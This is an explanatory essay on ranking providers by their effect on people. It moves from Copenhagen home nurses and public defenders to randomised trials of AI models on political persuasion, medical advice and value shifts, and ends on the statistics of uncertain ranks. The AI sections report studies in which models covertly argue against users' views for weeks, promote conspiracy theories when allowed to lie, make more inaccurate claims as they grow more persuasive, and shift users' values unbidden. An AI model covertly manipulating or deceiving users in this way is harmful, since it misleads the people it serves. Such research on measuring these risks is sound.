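For every pair of nurses in the same group, Johansen calculated the gap between the average outcomes of the children in their care, ignoring its direction. Such gaps are never negative, so their average is above zero even when all nurses are equally good. The shuffled data show how large this average would be by chance.

| Outcome | Average gap between two nurses | Expected by chance | Excess |
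|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Yearly income at ages 25–50 | DKK 27,722 | DKK 23,955 | DKK 3,768 |
| Months of breastfeeding | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Chance accounts for more than four fifths of the gaps in schooling and income. The rest is small, about one month of schooling and 1.4% of average income, but for these three outcomes none of the 1,000 shuffles produced an average gap as large as the real one.

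The excess is a lower limit on how much the nurses truly differed, because random errors hide some true differences as well as creating false ones. If true gaps and errors both follow bell curves, and the errors are about equally large for every pair, their squares add up. The true average gap in schooling is then

$$\sqrt{0.47^2 - 0.38^2} \approx 0.28 \text{ years},$$

and the same calculation gives about DKK 14,000 for income. Errors were larger for nurses with fewer children, so the true gaps probably lie somewhere between the excess and these figures.

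It is much easier to tell that nurses differ than to tell which of two nurses is better. If the true gap between two nurses averaged 0.28 years of schooling, the nurse whose children got more schooling would be the better one in only about 70% of pairs. If the gap averaged 0.09 years, that share would be about 56%. These figures are for children born in a single year, when the data included fewer than 100 children per nurse on average. Combining several years would help if a nurse's effect stayed the same from year to year.

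Johansen repeated the comparison on narrower samples. The archives list the nurses' districts for only some years, so Johansen may have placed some nurses in the wrong district and mistaken differences between neighbourhoods for the nurses' effects. Restricting the sample to children born in 1963 and 1965, when the lists are available, left the excess for schooling at 0.09 years and raised the excess for income to DKK 4,450. Nurses may also have been more likely to get families they already knew, so Johansen repeated the comparison among firstborn children. The excess fell to 0.06 years of schooling and DKK 1,928 of income, and chance could plausibly explain the income figure. Part of this drop is expected, because a smaller sample has more noise, which reduces the excess even if the nurses differ just as much.

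### Why nurses in different districts can't share a ranking

A nurse's estimated effect is always relative to her colleagues in the same district and year. Suppose the children assigned to one nurse get 0.5 more years of schooling than those assigned to her colleagues, while for a nurse in another district of the city the difference is 0.2 years. The first nurse may be better, or her colleagues may be worse. Comparing the two nurses' groups of children directly doesn't help, because their families and schools also differ.

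The study therefore supports 137 separate comparisons but not a ranking of all 112 nurses. A nurse who moved between two districts could link them, because she would have worked with both sets of colleagues, but only if she was equally effective in both places. Johansen avoids such assumptions. A similar problem would arise if one app randomly assigned its users to assistants A and B, and another app did the same with C and D. Without an assistant common to both apps, comparing the safety of A and C would require assuming that the two apps' users were alike.

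### The estimated gain from better matching

Some children may do better with one nurse and some with another. To allow for this, Johansen fitted a separate causal forest for each district and birth year, with each nurse as a treatment arm. The forests used traits including birth weight and length, sex, birth order, the parents' ages and the nurse's own rating of the family's social position. Johansen included only nurses with at least 100 children in that district and birth year, because estimates for nurses with few children are unreliable. This left 50,108 children for the analysis of income.

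The forests predict an outcome $\hat Y_i^j$ for each child $i$ with each nurse $j$. Johansen then looks for the allocation with the highest total,

$$\max_D \sum_i \sum_j \hat Y_i^j D_i^j,$$

where $D_i^j$ is 1 if child $i$ gets nurse $j$ and 0 otherwise. Every child must get exactly one nurse, and no nurse can exceed her capacity. Much of the paper is a proof that an algorithm can always find the best allocation in a reasonable time, even with many nurses and children.

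According to these predictions, the best allocation would have raised average income by 4%, from DKK 275,018 to DKK 286,101 a year. That is a gain of 1,815 US dollars in 2023 prices. A simpler method, which gives each child in turn the best nurse still available, would have achieved about half of that. For schooling, the best allocation would have added about two months. Johansen optimised each outcome separately, so a single allocation wouldn't necessarily have achieved both gains.

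The figure of 1,815 dollars is unreliable because the same predictions choose the allocation and measure its value. If an error makes a nurse look better for a child than she is, the algorithm is more likely to assign her that child, and the error then counts as a gain. Suppose two nurses are equally good for each of two children, and the four predictions have independent errors, typically of DKK 10,000. Half the time, swapping the nurses will appear to help, and the algorithm will swap them. Averaged over many such pairs, the reported gain is about DKK 4,000 per child, although the true gain is zero.

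The paper leaves this problem unresolved. The software left each child's own data out of that child's predictions, but the remaining errors still influence both the choice and the valuation. Johansen reports no standard error for the gain and doesn't check it against the outcomes of separate children. The shuffling test could also have shown how large a gain the method produces when nurses make no difference, but Johansen used it only for the average gaps. Johansen does acknowledge in the conclusion that the approach assumes sufficiently precise predictions.

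Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such a false gain can be. They simulated the matching of refugees to 43 American locations, using data built so that no matching could raise employment. Gradient-boosted trees trained on 33,000 simulated refugees gave an estimated gain of around 60%. Honest forests, which are closer to Johansen's method, overstated the gain only moderately, but Bastani and colleagues found larger errors when they changed the simulation. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) shows mathematically that matching on predicted employment is optimal if the predictions are perfectly calibrated, but could otherwise do worse than the existing placements.

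A gain measured this way can still be real. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, who ran the original refugee study, responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They re-estimated the gain from refugees who happened to have gone where the algorithm would have sent them, giving more weight to those whose placement had been unlikely. The original method had predicted that matching would raise employment by 13.2 percentage points, from 33.7%. The new estimate was 14.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 28.8), and a doubly robust version gave 9.6 points (−4.5 to 23.6). Some other versions had intervals entirely above zero. The original figure may therefore be about right, but the new estimates are too imprecise to show this convincingly.

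The same check would be much more precise for the nurses, because each group had only about six of them. Roughly one child in six, or more than 8,000 children, already had the nurse the best allocation would choose. Given how much incomes vary, the margin of error would be about DKK 3,500, well below the claimed gain of DKK 11,083.

Two findings give reason to doubt the figure until somebody does this check. Johansen cites a Norwegian study in which access to mother and child health centres raised earnings by about 2%, half the gain claimed for merely reassigning the Copenhagen nurses. Johansen also reports that in a trial among the same Copenhagen children, extending the visits from one year to three had no effect on income or schooling. Johansen answers that matching directs nurses to the children who benefit most. That could be true, but those children are also the hardest to identify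 from fewer than a dozen traits recorded around birth.

### Studies with two large arms

Comparisons are more precise when there are few options and many people are assigned to each. In *The Private Provision of Public Services*, Agafiev Macambira, Geruso and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 100,000 people in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. These people were randomly assigned to a publicly run plan or a private managed-care plan. Private plans cost 5.6% less, mainly because they managed prescriptions more tightly and steered patients towards cheaper drugs, with no measured loss of quality. When private plans also took over medical care, they saved little more, and quality and satisfaction were lower.

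The private plans therefore rank first on cost, but their ranking on quality depends on which services they run. Agafiev Macambira and colleagues could separate the two parts of the private plans. This is more useful to a government than an overall winner, because the government could hire private firms to manage prescriptions and keep medical care public. Developers could similarly learn from trials that vary only one part of an assistant, such as its memory.

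In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov (2022) compared public defenders, who work for a government office, with private attorneys whom the court appoints and pays by the case. Both represent San Francisco defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They normally get different cases, so their overall results aren't comparable. But when police arrest several people for the same incident, the public defender's office avoids representing more than one of them because their interests may conflict. Shem-Tov could therefore compare people charged over the same incident, in a sample of 7,164 defendants.

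Defendants with a public defender were 6.4% less likely to be convicted and 22% less likely to go to prison, and their expected prison terms were 10% shorter. In the whole sample, courts convicted 61% of defendants and sent 8% to prison, so the first two effects are roughly 4 and 2 percentage points.

This assignment is less clearly random than a coin toss, because a public defender had about an hour before the first hearing to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and decide which one to represent. Shem-Tov found that the choice was unrelated to the defendants' race, age, criminal record or the severity of their charges. The lawyer could still have preferred a defendant who seemed cooperative or had a good story, and the court records wouldn't show it. Shem-Tov considers this possible but unlikely.

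Interference is another possible problem, because one defendant's lawyer can affect a co-defendant's outcome. If the public defender's client gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the co-defendant, the co-defendant's outcome gets worse. The gap between the two outcomes would then exaggerate how much better public defenders are.

The result also applies to lawyers as a group. It doesn't show that any particular public defender is better than any particular private attorney, just as a comparison of two AI companies wouldn't rank their individual models. It also may not hold for other cases, since only about 15% of the defendants who needed a free lawyer were in cases with several defendants. Shem-Tov cites an earlier study of homicide cases in Philadelphia, where public defenders reduced prison time by 31% but didn't change the chance of conviction. Public defenders got better results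 in both cities, but the size of their advantage differed.

### The provider as treatment and as instrument

In all the studies described so far, the provider is the treatment. They estimate what happens when a person gets nurse A instead of nurse B, whatever the reason for the difference. Many studies of judges and doctors use the same kind of random assignment to estimate the effect of a decision, such as detaining a defendant before trial. These studies use the provider as an instrument, meaning a source of random variation in the decision.

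Suppose a court assigns defendants at random to two judges. Judge A detains 60% of them, and 30% of A's defendants reoffend within a year. Judge B detains 40%, and 34% reoffend. If the judge is the treatment, assignment to A rather than B lowers reoffending by 4 percentage points. An analyst who instead uses the judge as an instrument for detention attributes those 4 points to the extra 20% of defendants whom A detains, and estimates that detention lowers reoffending among them by 4/0.2 = 20 points.

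The second estimate needs two more assumptions. The strict judge must detain everyone the lenient judge would detain. The judges must also affect reoffending only through detention, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. If judge A also sends more people to drug treatment, some or all of the 4 points may come from the treatment. The estimate for detention would then be wrong, but assignment to A would still lower reoffending by 4 points.

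To rank AI assistants, researchers need to know only each one's overall effect. If users of assistant A see a doctor more often and come to less harm than users of B, A is safer for them. To conclude that the doctor visits prevented the harm, researchers would also have to assume that A's accuracy and tone made no difference.

The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to copy the best provider. In *Deep Causal Behavioral Policy Learning*, Knecht, Zink and colleagues (2025) propose training an AI model to do so. They would estimate which clinician gets the best results for each type of patient, train a neural network on all clinicians' orders for tests and treatments, and then fine-tune it on the best clinician's orders. To find the best clinician, they must assume that assignment is random among patients with the same records and that each clinician has seen enough patients of each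 type. They also assume that clinicians affect patients only through recorded actions. If the best doctor's patients recover because the doctor listens well, a model that copies the doctor's orders won't reproduce those results.

The researchers have so far tested only the general model, on 180,000 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. On average, the model gave an action about ten times higher probability when clinicians took it next than when they didn't. The researchers haven't yet ranked any clinicians or trained a model to copy one.

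### What made these comparisons possible

The nurses were stable providers. Between 88 and 101 of the 112 appear in the records in any given year, so most of them worked for years. A nurse may have improved with experience, but was still the same person at a baby's first birthday as at the two-week visit.

Each person also had one main provider. The Copenhagen analysis attributes each child to a single nurse, and San Francisco defendants rarely switched between public and private lawyers. Shem-Tov classified defendants by their first lawyer, so the few who switched couldn't distort the comparison. If families had been free to consult several nurses, the gaps between nurses would have been smaller and harder to interpret.

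The outcomes came from official records. Courts record every conviction, and Danish registers cover earnings and education even for people who never answer a survey. Johansen and collaborators matched 88,000 of the 92,902 nurse records to adult outcomes. A study that relied on questionnaires would have lost many more people over fifty years, and those who were doing badly might have been more likely to drop out.

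Long-run outcomes also take decades to measure, by which time the nurses have retired. Johansen suggests using early outcomes instead, because when the children assigned to a nurse did well early on, they also tended to do well later. If the city used these results to match every child to a nurse by algorithm, assignment would no longer be random, and nobody could reliably estimate the effects of new nurses or notice when the old estimates had gone out of date. Johansen therefore recommends continuing to assign some children at random.

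## Experiments that assign people at random to different AI models

Researchers who compare AI models can assign people to them at random, while those who compare nurses or lawyers depend on a staffing routine that happens to assign people fairly. In an online survey, researchers can randomly assign each participant to Claude, Gemini, GPT or Grok and keep the rest of the task the same. One model can talk with thousands of people at once, so the group assigned to each model can be large. Because all the participants come from one pool, researchers can also rank all the models together, which they couldn't do with the Copenhagen nurses.

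We learn much less about how models differ from comparing separate studies than from assigning people to models at random. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people, but the results varied widely. Most of the variation came from which model a study used, whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message, and what topic it argued about. When two studies differ in all three ways, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results is due to the model.

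### Two experiments on political opinions

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closest so far to ranking models by their effect on users. Its two experiments, with 19,145 people and seven models, measured how far a short conversation changed people's political opinions. Persuasion isn't harmful in itself, and the paper calls it a central feature of democracy. But the paper also treats it as a risk, because whoever controls an assistant could use the assistant to shift many people's opinions at once. A safety ranking on this outcome would therefore put the most persuasive model last.

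The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Each was randomly assigned one of two issues: whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, or whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. About 2,000 people talked with each of four models, which argued for the lower tuition or against the higher wage. Another 4,018 formed the placebo group, who watched an unrelated video or, because of a technical fault, saw a blank page. In a typical conversation, the participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

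Everyone then rated their agreement with the policy on a five-point scale. The main outcome was whether a person ended up on the chatbot's side. An effect of 0.224 means the share of people who did was 22.4 percentage points higher than in the placebo arm. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.224 (0.014) | 0.159 (0.012) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.209 (0.013) | 0.141 (0.012) |
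| GPT-4.1 | 0.190 (0.013) | 0.117 (0.011) |
| Grok 4 | 0.188 (0.013) | 0.127 (0.011) |

Claude was the most persuasive on both issues and Gemini came second, while the order of GPT-4.1 and Grok differed between the two issues. A later section covers which of these gaps could be due to chance.

The order of GPT-4.1 and Grok on the minimum wage also depends on how the analyst codes the answers. GPT-4.1 moved opinions by an average of 0.518 points on the full five-point scale and Grok by 0.460, but GPT-4.1 brought fewer people over to its side. Someone who goes from strongly supporting a higher wage to supporting it counts towards the average but not towards the share of people brought over.

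Between 1.4% and 2% of people in each chatbot arm left before answering the final questions, compared with 0.25% in the placebo arm. Because dropout was similar across the four models, it is a smaller worry for comparisons between models than for comparisons with the placebo.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and tested three newer models along with Grok 4 again. About 1,200 people talked with each model. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's own view, so each model argued both for and against each policy. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

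| The chatbot argued | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For lower fees | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| Against lower fees | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| For a higher wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Against a higher wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| All four combined | 18.7 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

The combined estimates have standard errors of about 3 to 5 points, mainly because the effects differ so much from row to row.

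Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, which is truer of last place than of first. Grok was the least persuasive in every row, and on the five-point scale as well. Claude came first in three of the four rows, but in only two on the five-point scale. In the other two, GPT-5 moved people further when it argued against lower fees (0.366, compared with 0.212 for Claude) and for a higher wage (0.520, compared with 0.409).

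Every model did better when it argued for a policy than when it argued against it. The people in the two groups were different, so this doesn't show that chatbots argue better for liberal positions. Those who opposed lower fees may have been easier to persuade than those who supported them. Comparisons between models within a row don't have this problem, because people were assigned to models at random.

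### How the system prompt changes the order

These results average over two system prompts. Half the conversations used a plain prompt, which instructed the model to persuade the user without specifying how. The other half used an information prompt, which instructed it to rely on facts and evidence. Each person's chatbot received one of the two prompts at random, so we can rank the models separately for each prompt.

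| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| Grok 4 | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
| Grok 4 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved from second to first, and Grok moved from last to second, just ahead of Gemini. GPT-5 became less persuasive on both issues and in both directions. Its effect fell most when it argued for a higher wage, from 28.4 percentage points to 6.4.

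This reversal is less likely to be a fluke because a similar one occurred in the first experiment, which had different participants and an older OpenAI model. In that experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from second place to last when it had the information prompt.

The experiments therefore rank configurations, meaning a model together with a particular prompt. Whether GPT-5 is more persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on how often each prompt is used. On these estimates, Claude has the higher average only if more than about a quarter of conversations use the information prompt. Claude came first overall because Chen and colleagues used that prompt in half of conversations, but GPT-5 would have come first if they had used it in a tenth.

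Both prompts differ from the ones people get when they use ChatGPT or Claude at home. To rank those products, researchers would have to assign people to use them with the developers' own system prompts, memory and settings.

Chen and colleagues also tried to explain the reversal. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten persuasion strategies. In conversations rated one point higher for calls to action, such as urging the user to phone a politician, opinion changes were 0.38 points larger on the five-point scale. Opinion changes were smaller in more argumentative conversations, and citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. With the information prompt, GPT-5 asked users fewer questions and averaged 1.2 for calls to action, compared with 1.8 with the plain prompt.

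This fits the reversal, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A chatbot may suggest phoning a politician mainly to people who have already started to agree, in which case the change of opinion leads to the suggestion. GPT-5 was also less argumentative with the information prompt, which by the same reasoning should have made it more persuasive. To identify the cause, researchers would have to assign the strategies at random too.

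### What size, training and prompts contribute

A larger set of experiments tests some parts of a configuration separately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025; final version in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the effect is the average difference in points from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The points measure how far opinions moved, so they can't be compared with the shares of people in the previous tables.

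The most persuasive model was a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, which moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5, Grok-3 by 9.1 and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but they differ in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a language model behaves after its initial training. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the older one. A ranking of GPT-4o made in 2024 would therefore have been out of date by March 2025, although the model's name had not changed.

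Size mattered less. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion. The gain was 1.8 points among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had tuned for conversation in the same way. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so a buyer choosing between leading models can't tell from their size which is more persuasive.

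Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points on average. The effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the leading commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar.

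The choice of prompt made a similar difference. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts. The information prompt was the most effective, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to persuade. Prompts based on storytelling or moral arguments had smaller effects, and some were less effective than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal details about the user added only 0.4 points.

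Most of these gains in persuasion went along with more factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But only 62% of its claims were accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% under a different prompt. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version. A safety ranking would therefore put the newer GPT-4o behind the older one on both persuasion and accuracy.

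The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. False claims may just be a side effect of generating many facts.

The effects of model, training and prompt also add up. Hackenburg and colleagues used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations, and used separate data to measure their effects, as an honest tree does. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points for these combinations, compared with 9.4 for the average one. About 30% of the claims made with the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate.

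The information prompt had different effects in the two studies, although Chen and colleagues copied it word for word from the earlier one. In the earlier British study, it made the models more persuasive overall, especially the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the later American experiments, it made no clear difference overall and made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive. Differences in participants and issues may also have contributed, but Chen and colleagues think the different models are a likely reason, because in their own experiments the prompt had opposite effects on different models. If they are right, researchers can't assume that a prompt that makes one model safer or more dangerous will do the same to the next version.

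### Refusals and ordinary conversations

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, every chatbot tried to persuade the user as instructed, and in the second, Claude refused in only one conversation. The rankings therefore show what someone who controls the system prompt could achieve with each model on ordinary political questions.

Models differ more when the request is plainly harmful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several leading models substantially raised belief in the theory when their prompt allowed them to lie. GPT-5.2 almost always refused, which would make it one of the safest models on this task, however persuasive it might be.

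The prompt mattered here too. Telling the other models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, so a single line in the system prompt could move a model a long way up the ranking.

Most users, and presumably most developers, haven't asked a chatbot to change users' politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared conversations in which the model was instructed to argue for a side with similar ones in which it only answered questions. Conversations with instructions to persuade clearly changed opinions, while the question-answering ones had no detectable effect. For the latter, the confidence interval ruled out an effect as large as the smallest one the researchers had said in advance they would care about. So models can differ a lot in how well they persuade on request but hardly at all in how they affect political opinions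 by default.

### Medical advice

In medicine, users usually want the assistant to influence them, and the question is whether they end up with the right answer. Bean and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Participants read a description of someone's symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them, and chose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

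The researchers first gave the same cases directly to the models.

| Model on its own | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% |

Even when the models were tested without users, their ranking depended on the task. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care.

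People who used the models did far worse than the models alone. Each model scored above 90% on identifying relevant conditions by itself, but users in the three groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. Users' results matter most to a health service, and no group did better on either measure than the control group, which had no AI.

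The conversations show why people using the models did so much worse than the models alone. Users often left out symptoms the model needed to know about. Models also mentioned the right condition along with several wrong ones, and users didn't always pick it out. *ChatBench* found that the gap between two models shrank when people used them, and in Bean and colleagues' study, people who used a model did no better than people who had no AI. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results didn't predict what happened with real people.

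The trial was too small to rank the three models reliably by their effect on users. With about 325 people in each group, and counting one answer per person, two models would need to differ by roughly 7 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. A health service could learn from the trial that none of the models had shown a benefit, but it would need a much larger trial to learn which was least bad.

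### Changes in what people value

An assistant can also influence people when neither they nor the developer wants it to. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) looked for such an effect with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay.

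Each participant worked through three dilemmas, the first and third without AI. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, or to read a fixed text compiled from the three models' answers. Each of these four arms had 50 people. All three models had the same prompt, which described them as a "thinking partner" and instructed them not to recommend anything.

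After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. Rahman and colleagues calculated a score for each person by subtracting the weight they gave to social values, such as tradition and care for others, from the weight they gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement. They compared the change in this score with the change among people who had only read the fixed text.

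All three models moved people towards personal values, GPT by 0.43 points, Claude by 0.38 and Gemini by 0.31. Almost all the movement came from values such as achievement and power. Participants didn't report caring noticeably less about other people.

The study was too small to rank the three models. The largest difference between them was about 0.12 points, and the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was 0.37 points or more. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference of 0.12 would take about ten times as many people, or 500 for each model. The study was large enough to detect an effect that the models shared, because that effect was three times the size of the differences between them.

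Conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the shift may come simply from thinking about the dilemma for longer. This affects the comparison with the fixed text more than the comparison between models, because users of the different models spent similar amounts of time.

Participants rated all three models favourably on seven measures, including trust and likeability, with no clear differences between the models. These ratings didn't reliably predict which participants' values had shifted, so a company that compared assistants by user satisfaction would have missed the effect.

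It is hard to say whether the shift is harmful, since it might benefit someone who neglects their own interests. The differences from the fixed-text group had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, a few minutes later, but the shift could still affect a decision someone makes while talking to the chatbot.

### From one session to months of use

All of these experiments measured people during or just after one session, but many people use the same assistant every day. Some effects last longer than the one on values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o.

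*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a much longer experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

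Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Even if the conversation's effect faded as fast as the effect in Britain, about 8 points would remain after a month.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to sit through a political argument. Survey participants are paid to talk about the minimum wage, but at home people mostly ask about other things. Covert arguments may also be weaker than open ones when the subject does come up, and the comparison doesn't separate these two explanations. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion from the lack of visible AI persuasion in real-world politics, but that evidence is weaker because successful covert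 persuasion would be hard to see.

The results also matter for ranking assistants, because a survey experiment gives every model the same amount of a user's attention, while in daily life the assistant influences how much it gets. Suppose assistant A moves opinions by 10 points in each political conversation and B by 6, but B steers users into three such conversations a month and A into one. If the effects add up, B moves opinions by 18 points a month and A by 10, so B would rank as more persuasive over a month of normal use even though a one-session experiment would put A first. The eight-week trial can't show whether this happens, because it compared a modified chatbot with an ordinary one, not rival models with each other.

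How long an experiment should last depends on the harm being studied. Someone with a sudden, severe headache may consult a chatbot once and then decide whether to call an ambulance. The single session in Bean and colleagues' trial is about the right length for studying that decision, even though participants were assessing somebody else's symptoms.

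## How far a ranking can be trusted, and whether it holds for every user

In the first persuasion experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first on immigration with an effect of 22.4 percentage points, and Grok 4 ranked last with 18.8. Each figure has a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points, so repeating the experiment with new participants could produce a different order. A ranking always has a first and a last place, even when the assistants are identical. Among the Copenhagen nurses, chance explained more than four fifths of the average gap in schooling.

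### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose that ten assistants each harm 4% of their users, and that a trial gives each assistant 1,000 users. Each estimated harm rate has a standard error of 0.62 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates is 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, and the highest is the same distance above it. By chance alone, the assistant ranked safest will therefore typically appear to harm about 3% of its users, and the one ranked most dangerous about 5%.

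If the true differences between assistants are typically as large as the errors in the estimates, and both follow bell curves, sorting by the estimates puts about 75% of pairs in the right order. Picking out the best is harder. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) considers selecting the top tenth of a long list under these conditions. Even with a rule that uses the exact distribution of true quality, a selected candidate has only about an even chance of belonging in the top tenth.

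An estimate usually ranks first partly because the true effect is large and partly because chance pushed the estimate up. Economists call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. Random assignment makes each estimate correct on average, but the largest one still tends to be too high. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated this with figures from JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for American school dropouts at 13 sites. The leading site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000 in earnings over two years. Its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time.

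The estimated effect of the lowest-ranked assistant tends to be too low, the opposite of the bias at the top of the table, as Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers*. A regulator who acts against that assistant will tend to overestimate how much worse it is than the others.

### Confidence sets for ranks

One remedy is to report the range of positions that the data allow for each assistant. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build this range from pairwise comparisons. For arm $j$ and every other arm $k$, they compute an interval for the difference in effect,

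$$\hat\theta_j - \hat\theta_k \pm c\,\hat s_{jk}, \qquad \hat s_{jk}^2 = \hat\sigma_{jj} + \hat\sigma_{kk} - 2\hat\sigma_{jk},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{jj}$ is the variance of arm $j$'s estimate and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ the covariance between two estimates. The multiplier $c$ is large enough for all the intervals to be right at once with 95% probability. To find it, a computer simulates the errors many times and records the largest standardised difference each time. If $a$ of the $K$ arms are clearly better than $j$ and $b$ are clearly worse, arm $j$'s rank lies between $a + 1$ and $K - b$. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe free software for this in *csranks*.

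Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method by ranking five American areas by the upward mobility of children who grow up there. Trenton has the third-highest estimate. Linton's estimate is clearly higher and Albany's is clearly lower, but Trenton's can't be reliably distinguished from Gordon's or Jordan's, so its true rank could be 2, 3 or 4.

With four models and six pairs, $c$ is about 2.57. On immigration, Claude leads Grok by 0.036. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the standard error of this gap would be $\sqrt{0.014^2 + 0.013^2} \approx 0.019$, and the gap would have to exceed 2.57 × 0.019 ≈ 0.049. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.06. A Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of pairs, which raises it to 0.36.

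This calculation overstates the noise, because every model's effect is measured against the same placebo group. If that group were unusually hostile to the policy, all four effects would be too large by the same amount and the gaps between models wouldn't change. The covariance term removes this shared error. If half of the 4,018 people in the placebo group answered about immigration, the standard error falls to about 0.016 and the required gap to 0.041. The observed gap is still too small, so on this outcome each of the four models could hold any rank.

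The models differ more clearly on other outcomes from the same experiments. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, and the gap needed to tell them apart if their errors were independent.

| Outcome | Highest and lowest | Gap | Standard error, at most | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, share persuaded | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
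| Immigration, five-point scale | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.118 |
| Minimum wage, share persuaded | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
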